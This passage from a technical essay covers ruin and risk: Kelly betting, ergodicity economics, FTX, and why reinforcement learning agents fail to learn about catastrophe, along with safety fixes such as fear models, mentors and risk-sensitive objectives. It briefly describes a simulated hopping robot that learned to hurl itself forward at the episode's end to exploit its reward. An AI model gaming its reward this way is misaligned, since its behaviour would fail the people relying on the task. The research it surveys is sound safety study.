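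Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, including those of a choice made only once. Expected utility is an average weighted by probabilities, and no one needs to receive that average, over time or across copies. The theory's standard justifications are axioms about consistent preference, which don't involve averages over people or over time.

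Doctor and colleagues also construct a case in which maximizing the growth rate leads to a terrible choice. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power 200,000. B gives a 99.97 percent chance of $10 million. But its rare disaster shrinks wealth so much that its expected growth rate is far below A's, so a growth maximizer chooses A and is certain to end up with almost nothing. A defender can answer that three rounds are too few for a long-run criterion, and that B would do worse over a very long sequence. But a defender who says this gives up the claim to a general rule for decisions, and Doctor and colleagues can build a similar example for any fixed number of rounds. The case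 also shows an odd property of the logarithm, which is that two worthless sums can differ enormously on a logarithmic scale.

Doctor and colleagues argue that Meder and colleagues' analysis of the experiment wrongly treated each intermediate result as money received. Subjects made 312 choices in each setting, but their payout was based on only ten of them, chosen at random. Multiplied gambles are also harder to evaluate, and people tend to be more cautious when they can't work out the odds. This could explain at least part of the change in behaviour without appeal to growth.

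The argument resumed in *Econ Journal Watch*. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Ford and Kay describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimization with "a new metaphysical justification". They argue that growth-optimal rules always conflict with expected utility theory, and that any general theory of decisions needs psychology. Peters and ten co-authors answered in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023). They took Ford and Kay to mean that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, which would make it trivial and identical to a form of expected utility. They counter that uncertainty is large where the model operates, and cite experiments in which the two theories make different predictions. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024),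 Ford and Kay reject this account of their argument and conclude that their criticism remains unanswered.

Doctor and colleagues are right on the logical point, because an expected utility is well defined whether or not any process is ergodic. Peters's warning applies more to reinforcement learning than to economics. An economist can choose a curved utility function, but an agent rewarded with the change in its wealth maximizes only expected wealth. Log wealth is a better default if the agent's owner has one stock of money, reinvests it and has no fixed end date, though choosing it is still a judgement about what the owner wants.

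### Drawdowns and overbetting

Even owners who want growth seldom bet the full Kelly amount, because the losses along the way can be severe. The reasoning behind Lundberg's bound gives an upper limit on the probability of such losses. For the 60 percent coin and a 20 percent stake, if wealth W starts at 1, the expected value of 1/W after a toss is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. Because this expectation stays constant, the chance of wealth ever falling to a share x of its starting value is at most x. A Kelly bettor therefore has up to a 50 percent chance of losing half the starting wealth at some point, and up to a 10 percent chance of losing nine tenths. The true figures are somewhat lower, because a loss can carry wealth past the threshold.

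The table applies the same method to other stakes.

| Stake | Growth per toss | Median wealth after 100 tosses, starting from 1 | Chance of ever losing half, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.4 | 0.7% |
| 10% (half Kelly) | 1.5% | 4.5 | 12% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 4.4 | 80% |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.8 | 100% |

Growth reaches zero at a stake of about 39 percent, nearly twice the Kelly stake. A ratio near two is typical of small, roughly symmetrical bets. If m is the average profit per unit staked and v its variance, staking a fraction f of the bankroll gives a growth rate of approximately mf − vf²/2, which peaks at m/v and returns to zero at 2m/v. A bettor who stakes more than this loses almost everything in the long run, even though the bet is favourable. Any stake between the Kelly stake and the zero point gives the same growth as some smaller stake, but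 with more risk. A 30 percent stake, for example, gives about the same growth as a 10 percent stake, but a far greater chance of losing half the bankroll.

Ziemba reports a simulation of 1,000 runs, each starting with a wealth of 1,000 and consisting of 700 bets with an expected profit of 14 percent per bet. Kelly bettors had a median final wealth of 17,269, compared with 8,043 for bettors who staked half as much. The worst Kelly run ended with 18 and the worst half-Kelly run with 145. About 13 percent of the Kelly runs made no profit, compared with about 5 percent of the half-Kelly runs.

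Losing streaks cause much of the damage. In 1,000 tosses of the 60 percent coin, the longest run of losses is typically about seven. A run of seven costs a Kelly bettor 79 percent of wealth and a half-Kelly bettor 52 percent. *A Rational Risk Policy?* (2023) suggests that people who expect such streaks are more likely to keep to their policy when one occurs.

The Kelly rule also depends on knowing the odds. Suppose the bettor believes the coin wins 60 percent of the time, but it actually wins 55 percent. The correct stake is 10 percent, and the bettor's 20 percent stake makes growth slightly negative despite the real edge. The opposite mistake does much less harm. Someone who stakes 10 percent on a coin that wins 60 percent of the time still gets three quarters of the maximum growth.

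This asymmetry is a good reason for fractional Kelly, the practice of staking a fixed share, often half, of the Kelly amount. Ziemba's extreme example is an investment by Mohnish Pabrai with an estimated 80 percent chance of at least doubling, a 19 percent chance of breaking even and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5 percent of wealth, but Pabrai invested 10 percent. Few investors could tell a 1 percent risk of total loss from a 3 percent one, and the same money could go to other opportunities.

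Risk-constrained Kelly betting maximizes growth subject to a limit on drawdown risk. If an owner wants at most a 10 percent chance of ever losing half their wealth, the bound above allows a stake of about 9.3 percent on the 60 percent coin, which gives growth of about 1.4 percent a toss. Other ways of penalizing risk can rule out betting altogether. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (2022) divides the average growth of log wealth by its volatility, and the best stake on this coin by that measure is zero.

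Another problem arises when a bettor is offered better odds before an earlier bet settles. In a paradox named after Todd Proebsting, a bettor has an even chance of winning at odds of 2 to 1 and stakes the Kelly amount, 25 percent of wealth. Someone then offers odds of 5 to 1 on the same outcome. Maximizing expected log wealth again, the bettor adds 22.5 percent, for a total of 47.5 percent. If the better odds had been available from the start, the Kelly stake would have been only 40 percent. If the odds instead start at 2 to 1 and keep doubling, the bettor commits a quarter of the remaining money each time, and the total stake approaches all of the bettor's wealth, with an even chance of losing it.

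The bettor's mistake is to treat each offer as the last. Someone who knew at the start that there was an even chance of a later 5 to 1 offer would stake nothing at 2 to 1 and wait. The myopic log reward fails here because the first stake is still at risk when the bettor makes the next decision. Here too, an agent needs to look ahead, and its model has to include the offers that might follow.

### Ruin that no stake controls

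A Kelly bettor controls risk by choosing how much to stake. Kelly named reinvestment and the ability to vary the stake as the theory's essential requirements, and the delivery robot's owner has neither. The owner can't send only part of the robot through the crowd, and points from one delivery don't make the next delivery larger. When gains add in this way, Kelly advised maximizing the expected total.

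A designer could still use the logarithm of the owner's wealth. But if the robot is all the owner has, destroying it reduces that wealth to zero, and the penalty is again infinite.

The logarithm gives usable answers if the owner has other assets, but the answers depend on how large those assets are. For example, on a single trip with a robot worth 800 points, with the earlier rewards of 90 and 80 and the same 1 percent risk, an owner with 1,000 points elsewhere should choose the safe route, and one with 5,000 should choose the direct route. The Kelly rule can't determine the size of those other assets, and for losses such as a death or an extinction there may be no sensible figure to use. As Doctor and colleagues point out, growth rates aren't defined for outcomes that have no quantity attached.

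Careful staking also doesn't protect a bettor against losses from outside the bets. A bettor who keeps all of their money with one bookmaker can stake 10 percent at a time and still lose everything if the bookmaker fails. Customers of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced this kind of risk in November 2022, when the exchange stopped withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy.

### Bankman-Fried and FTX

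Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, rejected the Kelly rule on Twitter in December 2020. He discussed a bet with a 10 percent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake for someone with $100,000 is about $10,000, but Bankman-Fried preferred something like $50,000 because, he said, his own utility was closer to linear than logarithmic.

This is more defensible than it may sound, because Bankman-Fried planned to give the money away, and a donor who supplies a small part of the funds for a large cause has little reason to value the last dollar less than the first. If utility is the logarithm of the total that all donors can spend on the cause, the best stake on the 60 percent coin is 20 percent of that total. A donor who holds less than a fifth of it should therefore stake everything, provided the other donors aren't making the same bet. The example bet was also less reckless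 than its size suggests, because the prize is so large that a stake of five times the Kelly amount still has a positive growth rate, about 38 percent of the maximum.

The same calculation shows that the argument for staking everything stops applying once a donor holds a large share of the pool. A donor who starts with 1 percent of the pool and wins five all-or-nothing bets in a row holds about 24 percent of it, and should then stop staking everything. By 2022 Bankman-Fried was among the largest funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. For causes that relied on his funding, a total loss would have removed more than a small share of the pool.

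Bankman-Fried went further in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen in March 2022. Cowen proposed a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying the existing one. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly, with some caveats. Ten rounds raise the expected number of Earths by 22 percent but leave only a 0.12 percent chance that any survive. Someone with linear utility can know both figures and still play, so an opponent has to dispute the utility function or question whether the people affected agreed to the bet, rather than explain the odds again.

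FTX had passed billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. FTX's collapse is weak evidence against near-linear utility as a theory of value, because a bettor who repeatedly stakes everything already expects to go broke in almost every run. It also doesn't show that Kelly stakes would have saved the company, since the Kelly rule assumes that bettors use their own money and know the odds.

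FTX's collapse shows what happens when the person choosing the stakes doesn't own all the money at risk. Customers bore losses they had not agreed to, much as policyholders bear the shortfall in the dividend problem. Bankman-Fried's public argument was about a risk that the bettor had weighed and accepted. It left out the customers' losses and their consent, whatever the shape of his own utility function.

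## Why training can fail to teach an agent about ruin

The Kelly bettor, the insurer and the delivery robot mostly knew their odds. A learning agent has to estimate them from experience, so it can fail to learn about the risk of ruin even when its objective weights ruin correctly. Its experience may contain no ruin, or the training code may record ruin incorrectly. An agent can also learn to avoid ruin and later forget.

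### Ruin too rare to sample

Suppose the crowd destroys the delivery robot on 0.1 percent of direct trips, and the owner has correctly set the penalty for losing it at 20,000 points. With the same rewards as before, a direct trip is worth 0.999 × 90 − 0.001 × 20,000, or about 70 points. The safe route is worth 80, so even a myopic agent should take it.

An agent that estimates these values from experience will often get them wrong, even if the owner replaces every lost robot. After 500 direct trips, there is a 61 percent chance that the agent has lost no robots, in which case it values the direct route at 90. If it has lost one, its estimate is about 50. No record of 500 trips gives an estimate close to the true value of 70. Reducing the standard error to 5 points, half the gap between the routes, takes about 16,000 direct trips. If the risk were ten times smaller and the penalty ten times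 larger, the expected loss would be the same, but the agent would need about 160,000 trips for the same precision.

Liu and Feng (2022) describe a related difficulty for neural networks in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A training algorithm adjusts a network's parameters along a gradient, which it estimates by averaging over samples of experience. If only a fraction ρ of the samples contains information about safety, the rest add noise. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of this estimate is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be without that noise. The proof assumes that informative and uninformative samples produce gradients of similar size, which is most plausible early in training. If one sample in a million is informative, the algorithm needs at least a million times as many samples for the same precision. Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles,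 so an equally safe self-driving car would have to drive that far, on average, to experience one.

One remedy is to train mainly on dangerous situations. Liu and Feng point out that the algorithm needs near misses as well as crashes to learn which actions prevent a crash. If crashes are more common in training than in reality, the agent will also overestimate the risk unless the designer corrects for this. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing predictors of such events tend either to be too conservative or to overlook real dangers. Its method raises the share of dangerous cases in the training data in stages.

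### Resets after failure

Resets let an agent experience ruin many times, but they can also hide how much future reward ruin takes away. When someone destroys the robot in training, the code should record the end of the episode, after which no more rewards arrive. If it instead records the replacement robot at the depot as the next state, the learning algorithm gives a destroyed robot the value of a new one. In the original example, with a 1 percent risk, no penalty and γ = 0.99 per trip, always taking the direct route is worth about 4,480 and always taking the safe route is worth 8,000. With the recording error, the direct route appears to be worth 8,910.

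*Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) reports that algorithms developed for episodic training often fail even on simple tasks when nobody resets the environment. Some researchers therefore train a second policy to return the agent to its starting conditions, but this can't work once the agent has entered an absorbing state. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), simulated walking robots could jump off a cliff and then stayed at the bottom until they requested an external reset. Such resets are often impractical outside a simulator.

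Shaik and Venkataraman tested several such methods in a corridor containing a region that pulled the agent inwards harder than its motors could push. As the region grew, agents without resets fell in more often, including those with learned reset policies or explicit safety constraints. None got stuck in an otherwise identical corridor where the motors were stronger than the pull. One method that plans with a learned model of its environment also got trapped while exploring, but its final policy crossed the region fast enough to escape. A single physical robot might not have survived long enough to learn that policy.

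### Time limits shorter than the exposure

Most training episodes also end after a fixed number of steps, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show how this can affect the best policy, using an example with two states. In the first, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second is a trap where the agent loses 1 point on every later step. When the episode has a fixed length, the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. This is correct if the task ends there, but if it continues after training, the agent gains 1 point once and then loses 1 point on every step forever.

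The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot that earned rewards for moving forward. An agent that knew how much time remained learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode to gain a little distance, though it would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

For tasks that continue, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating a time limit differently from a real failure. After a failure, the learning target is just the last reward, r. After a time limit, it should be

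r + γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the state in which time ran out. With this change, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the same correction raised total reward by about 10 to 20 percent. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) notes that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it, though common simulated walking tasks stop after 1,000 steps by default.

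The correction works only if the agent has learned the value of the state where the episode stopped. In the earlier example of damage that destroys the robot after 20 trips, suppose every training episode starts with an undamaged robot and lasts ten trips. No episode includes a destroyed robot, so the agent learns V(s′) without any evidence of the danger. The designer would have to use longer episodes or start some of them with an already damaged robot.

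### Clipped rewards

Designers sometimes limit the size of rewards to keep training stable. The early deep Q-network agents for Atari games learned from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. Clipping can remove most of a carefully chosen penalty. In the example with a 0.1 percent risk, clipping rewards to between −100 and 100 leaves the 90 and 80 points unchanged but cuts the penalty from 20,000 to 100. The direct route then averages 89.8 points, so the agent takes it.

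With limits of −1 and 1, the agent chooses the safe route, but for the wrong reason. Both routes now earn a reward of 1 for a completed trip, so any risk makes the direct route worse, and the agent would avoid the crowd even if the penalty for losing the robot were only 1 point. Dividing every reward by 20,000 would preserve the correct ranking, but the difference between 90 and 80 would shrink to 0.0005, which might be hard for a network to learn.

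### Exposure missing from the state

An agent can't learn how close it is to ruin if its description of the state omits the relevant quantity, such as how much a trader has borrowed relative to their own money. A trader who has borrowed 1 dollar for every dollar of their own loses half their money when prices fall 25 percent. If they had borrowed 4 dollars for every dollar of their own, they would lose everything in the same fall and be left in debt.

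Suppose an agent holds assets and has either a small or a large debt. In 5 percent of periods, prices fall far enough to ruin it if the debt is large, but not if it is small. If the agent's state includes prices but not debt, it can't distinguish these two situations. An agent that had the large debt in a tenth of its training periods would learn that holding the assets carries a 0.5 percent risk of ruin, although the true risk is zero with the small debt and 5 percent with the large one. If the agent later borrows heavily more or less often than it did in training, the estimate will no longer match even its average risk.

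In the growth example, Chen's agent sees its stock of points and never reaches catastrophe if it starts with 100. If it couldn't see the stock and had to take the same action at every level, always gambling would earn more than always playing safe. By the reasoning behind Lundberg's bound, always gambling carries a 15 to 23 percent chance of eventual catastrophe.

Pardo and colleagues found similar confusion when agents couldn't see the time remaining. In one task, a car in a queue had to reach an exit before time ran out. Staying in the queue gave it a 50 percent chance of advancing at each step. Overtaking raised the chance to 80 percent but added a 10 percent chance of a crash. Agents that saw the remaining time learned when overtaking was worth the risk. The others learned poorer strategies, which varied with the random starting conditions of training.

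Adding the missing quantity to the state may not be enough, because that quantity may never settle, as Baumann and colleagues note of wealth in the coin toss. The agent can then reach levels of wealth or debt that it rarely or never encountered in training.

### Forgetting a catastrophe

An agent may learn about ruin correctly and then lose that knowledge. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018; first released in 2016) demonstrated this with deep Q-networks, which usually train on a store of recent experience. Once an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, examples of them gradually disappear from the store. Further training can then change the network's estimates for dangerous states, because all states share the same parameters, and the agent may eventually try the dangerous actions again. A larger penalty for catastrophes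 doesn't help once the store no longer contains examples of them.

In a simple test game called Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill moves left or right by 0.01 at each step, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position, from 0 to 1. Falling off either end is a catastrophe. A good policy goes right until the player is close to the edge, then goes left. A deep Q-network learned to avoid falling, but with more training it started going right from every position. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, it kept failing at a constant rate.

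Lipton and colleagues' solution adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates whether a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. It learns as follows:

1. After a catastrophe, the agent stores the states just before it, up to the fear radius, as dangerous. It stores earlier states as safe.
2. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. It keeps all the dangerous ones, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.
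3. The main network trains towards a target that includes a penalty for fear.

The target is

r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where Q is the estimated value of an action, F(s′) is the fear model's score for the next state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues leave the discount factor out of this formula. After a catastrophe, the target is simply r − λ. The agent increases λ gradually from zero, which made training more stable.

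Half of the fear model's training examples are dangerous, so its score is higher than the true probability of catastrophe when dangerous states are rarer than that in the agent's actual experience. If they make up 1 percent of that experience, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a risk of about 1 percent. The penalty then makes the agent more cautious than the same λ would with accurate probabilities.

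Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent loses through this caution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and an optimal policy spends at most a share ε of its time in dangerous states, then the best policy under the fear penalty earns at most λε less per step than the optimal policy. With ε = 1 percent, the loss is at most 0.005 for λ = 0.5 and at most 0.4 for λ = 40, the value they used in Adventure Seeker. The proof also implies that the fearful policy spends no more time in danger than the optimal one. They also prove that the loss from an imperfect fear model shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Both results concern the best policy under the penalty, so only experiments can show whether an agent that keeps training still forgets.

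In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the pole-balancing game, a model with a short fear radius sometimes signaled danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer recover, so Lipton and colleagues increased the radius to 20. Agents that only replayed catastrophes more often did no better than the standard agent.

Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The fearful agents scored higher than the standard agents in all three. They lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but about as many in Seaquest. The researchers suggest that trading lives for points may have been worthwhile in Seaquest.

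These experiments don't establish how common forgetting is in later agents. Any agent is at risk in principle if its network keeps training on recent experience after it has learned to avoid catastrophe. PPO discards old experience even sooner than a deep Q-network. Yet in Shaik and Venkataraman's table-top task, PPO agents trained with resets for 10 million steps never ended a test run in a trap. This is only weak evidence against forgetting, because the test wasn't designed to detect relapses during continued training. Designers can avoid the problem by stopping training and keeping a policy that works, but that policy can't adapt if conditions change.

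### Exploration when mistakes are permanent

An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn what they do, and one of them may be fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that any agent designed to eventually learn to act optimally faces this problem.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent asymptotically optimal, in the strong sense, if its expected return approaches the best available from its current position in every environment that a computer could simulate. Even an agent that has fallen into a trap can meet this standard, since no other policy would do better from there. They also assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Under these conditions, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or become permanently inaccessible. The agent will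 therefore either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because for an agent in the real world it would mean a severe loss of ability.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some behaviour only a limited number of times. Its experience is then consistent with an environment in which one more try would bring maximal rewards forever.
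2. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every environment can't ignore this possibility, so it must try every behaviour again and again.
3. If some behaviour has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

An agent that weighs the risks can avoid this by giving up on optimality. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always pays 0.5. Another action pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it never starts paying. With γ = 0.9, it is worth trying the second action once at the start. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the agent becomes almost certain that the action will never pay, and it should stop exploring. It may miss a reward, but its decision is reasonable given its beliefs. However, an agent whose initial beliefs are too optimistic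 will explore too much.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can also learn about dangerous actions from someone who already knows them. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Because Mentee explores by deferring to the mentor, its exploration is as safe as the mentor's behaviour, but it could still enter a fatal state by generalizing wrongly from what it has learned.

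In one experiment, Mentee moved around a 10-by-10 grid where about a fifth of the squares were traps that deducted 30 points on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose about 7 percent of its moves.

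Plaut and colleagues ask how much help an agent needs. Their agent maximizes the product of its chances of surviving each round and can ask what a mentor would do. It never observes those chances, since in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, so a regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is certain not to.

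Without further restrictions, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds provably has a worst-case regret that approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many equal sections. One of two actions is perfectly safe in each section, but knowing which one provides no information about any other section.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds. In the paper's construction, a wrong action carries an average risk of ruin of about 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks the mentor only 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. Its chance of surviving the whole run is less than 1 in 50,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. The agent could learn everything here by asking once in each section, which would take only 1 percent of the rounds. But for any rule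 under which the share of rounds spent asking shrinks to zero, a long enough run allows a harder problem with far more sections than questions.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. For some classes, the situations also mustn't be too concentrated on a few cases. Both results assume local generalization, meaning an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method but occasionally asks the mentor for help at random. It also asks when the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which it asked and the mentor took the action it is considering. Under these assumptions, regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help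 approach zero.

The guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, so may the agent.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards. In its setting, actions can permanently change which states the agent can reach, and nobody resets the agent. The paper gives the example of a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can reliably choose correctly without outside information.

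Regret here compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. An agent trapped in the bad state keeps accumulating regret, even though it would count as successful under asymptotic optimality. The proof splits regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches, then shows that an algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe keeps both small. Over time, the average regret per step approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

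This can take an extremely long time when states are complex. The bound on the number of questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. If n is 10, the bound is about 530,000 questions in a million steps, ignoring constants. The algorithm must also see the full state and measure exactly how much it differs from earlier states. The paper says the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggests that starting with a set of recorded experience could greatly reduce the number of questions.

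### Practising in a simulator

A simulator seems to avoid most of these problems, since an agent can crash in it a million times without harming anyone. The designer can also make rare dangers common and start episodes just before a failure. This works well when the danger follows from known physics, as when a robot might fall over or push an object off a table. Cohen and colleagues compare this protected learning to childhood, when parents try to keep mistakes recoverable, so that a child may break an arm but not a neck.

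Simulators are less reliable when the danger depends on how people behave. Liu and Feng note that errors in modelling other road users create gaps between simulation and reality, and that even a small absolute error matters when dangerous behaviour is very rare. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations its designers didn't simulate. An agent can't learn about a type of failure by practising in a simulator that leaves it out.

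In the example with a 20,000-point penalty, suppose the simulator sets the risk in the crowd at 0.01 percent when the real risk is 0.1 percent. The agent will value the direct route at about 88 points and take it, and more simulated trips will only reinforce that estimate. The simulator only has to put the risk on the correct side of about 0.05 percent, the level above which the safe route is better. But to be 95 percent confident that the real risk is below that level, the owner would need about 6,000 real trips through the crowd without losing a robot.

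## Risk-sensitive objectives and where they fail

Several alternatives to expected return lower a policy's score when its returns vary or its worst returns are very bad. These objectives protect against ruin only if they cover the whole run, and they are harder to optimize than expected return.

### Three replacements for expected return

Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought exponential utility into Markov decision processes in 1972. If G is the return, the score of a policy is

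−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)]

where β, a positive number, sets the aversion to risk. For small β, this is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, the worst returns dominate the score.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives an example in which an agent on a grid commits to one of six prizes at increasing distances. With γ = 0.8, the best choice by expected return is an even chance of 70 or nothing. At β = 0.5 the best choice is a more distant prize of 40 or 10, and at β = 1.5 it is a sure 20, which is further away still. At β = 0.5, the chance of 70 or nothing scores only 1.386, which is (ln 2)/β. A larger prize wouldn't help, because a policy that returns nothing with probability p cannot score more than ln(1/p)/β.

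The second replacement is the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

E[G] − λ Var(G)

The mean-variance score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance, is easy to explain, but it penalizes good surprises as well as bad ones. With λ = 0.1, a sure payment of 1 scores 1. A gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 100 otherwise scores about −77, even though it never pays less than the sure payment. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out that mean-variance scores are not coherent, meaning they do not satisfy a standard set of axioms for measuring risk.

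CVaR is coherent. It is the average return in the worst share α of runs, and the agent tries to make it as high as possible. An equivalent formula is

CVaR = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)] }

The formula for CVaR takes a return b and subtracts 1/α times the average shortfall below b. The b that maximizes the result is the value at risk, the return at the edge of the worst share α of outcomes. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) also describes CVaR as a contest with an adversary, who may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α to make the average return as low as possible. When α is 5 percent, the adversary can make a bad outcome up to 20 times as likely.

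Exponential utility is the easiest of the three to learn. Without discounting, it has its own Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ −(1/β) ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) e^(−β[r(s, a) + V(s′)])

The exponential objective has a Bellman equation over the ordinary states because the exponential of a sum is a product. Past rewards multiply the expectation for every available action by the same factor, so they don't affect which action is best. Variance and CVaR have no such equation over the ordinary states. The usual method for CVaR is to sample a batch of runs, keep the fraction α with the lowest returns, and adjust the policy to improve those returns.

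Another method, distributional reinforcement learning, estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. The agent can then calculate any of the three scores from the same estimate. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) reports a result by Lim and Malik that using this estimate to choose, at each step, the action whose future returns have the highest CVaR doesn't maximize the CVaR of the whole return. Moghimi and colleagues' method therefore also gives the agent a running total of its past rewards. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* and similar work extend the distributional approach to weighted averages of CVaR at several levels.

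### Risk per step and risk over the whole run

Suppose each step offers a choice between a sure 85 points and a gamble. The gamble pays 100 with probability 0.999, and otherwise pays nothing and ends all future reward. The worst 5 percent of the gamble's outcomes are the 0.1 percent that pay nothing and 4.9 percent that pay 100, so their average, the one-step CVaR, is 98. An agent that maximizes one-step CVaR therefore gambles on every step, and over 1,000 steps it has a 63 percent chance of ruin.

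The agent would reject the gamble if the CVaR level were below 0.67 percent. But at any fixed level, it would still accept some smaller risks that build up to near-certain ruin over many steps. The agent is still myopic, and its caution applies only to the current step's reward.

Muni and colleagues distinguish two ways of including the future. Static risk applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole run. Nested risk applies it at every step, to the reward plus the value of later steps, which already includes their risk. Solving the example for 1,000 steps without discounting gives the following policies.

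| What the agent maximizes | When it gambles | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of each step's reward, at 5% | always | 63% |
| Expected total reward | last 162 steps | 15% |
| Exponential utility of the total, β = 0.001 | last 29 steps | 2.9% |
| Nested CVaR, at 5% | last 8 steps | 0.8% |
| CVaR of the total reward, at 5% | last 7 steps | 0.7% |

Looking ahead reduces the risk of ruin more than risk aversion does here. A risk-neutral agent that considers reward over the whole run is much safer than a risk-averse agent that considers only one step. Making the agent that looks ahead risk-averse as well removes most of the gambles it still takes near the end of the run.

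Discounting can still make distant ruin count for little under any of these objectives. With γ = 0.99, losing all the sure rewards after step 500 reduces the discounted return by about 56 points, less than the reward for one safe step at the start. Under exponential utility, the agent's effective risk aversion also shrinks with the discounted rewards, falling to 0.7 percent of its original strength after 500 steps. Moghimi and colleagues prove that an agent with smooth utility becomes nearly risk-neutral about the distant future. They use this to justify an approximation in which the agent follows its risk preferences up to a planning horizon and then switches to a risk-neutral policy. This saves computation, but an agent that faces the same danger on every step would be cautious only at first.

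### Why past rewards matter

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a designer generally cannot get the same caution by changing the reward for each state and action. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. If two Markovian rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, then the return from one must equal the return from the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. No Markovian reward therefore adds up to an exponential, logarithmic or quadratic function of the original return.

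The right choice can depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose the agent wants to minimize its average shortfall below a total of 11, and its last decision is between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, the gamble is better, with an average shortfall of 5.5 instead of 6. If it has already earned 5, the sure payment is better, with a shortfall of 1 instead of an average of 3. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't produce both choices.

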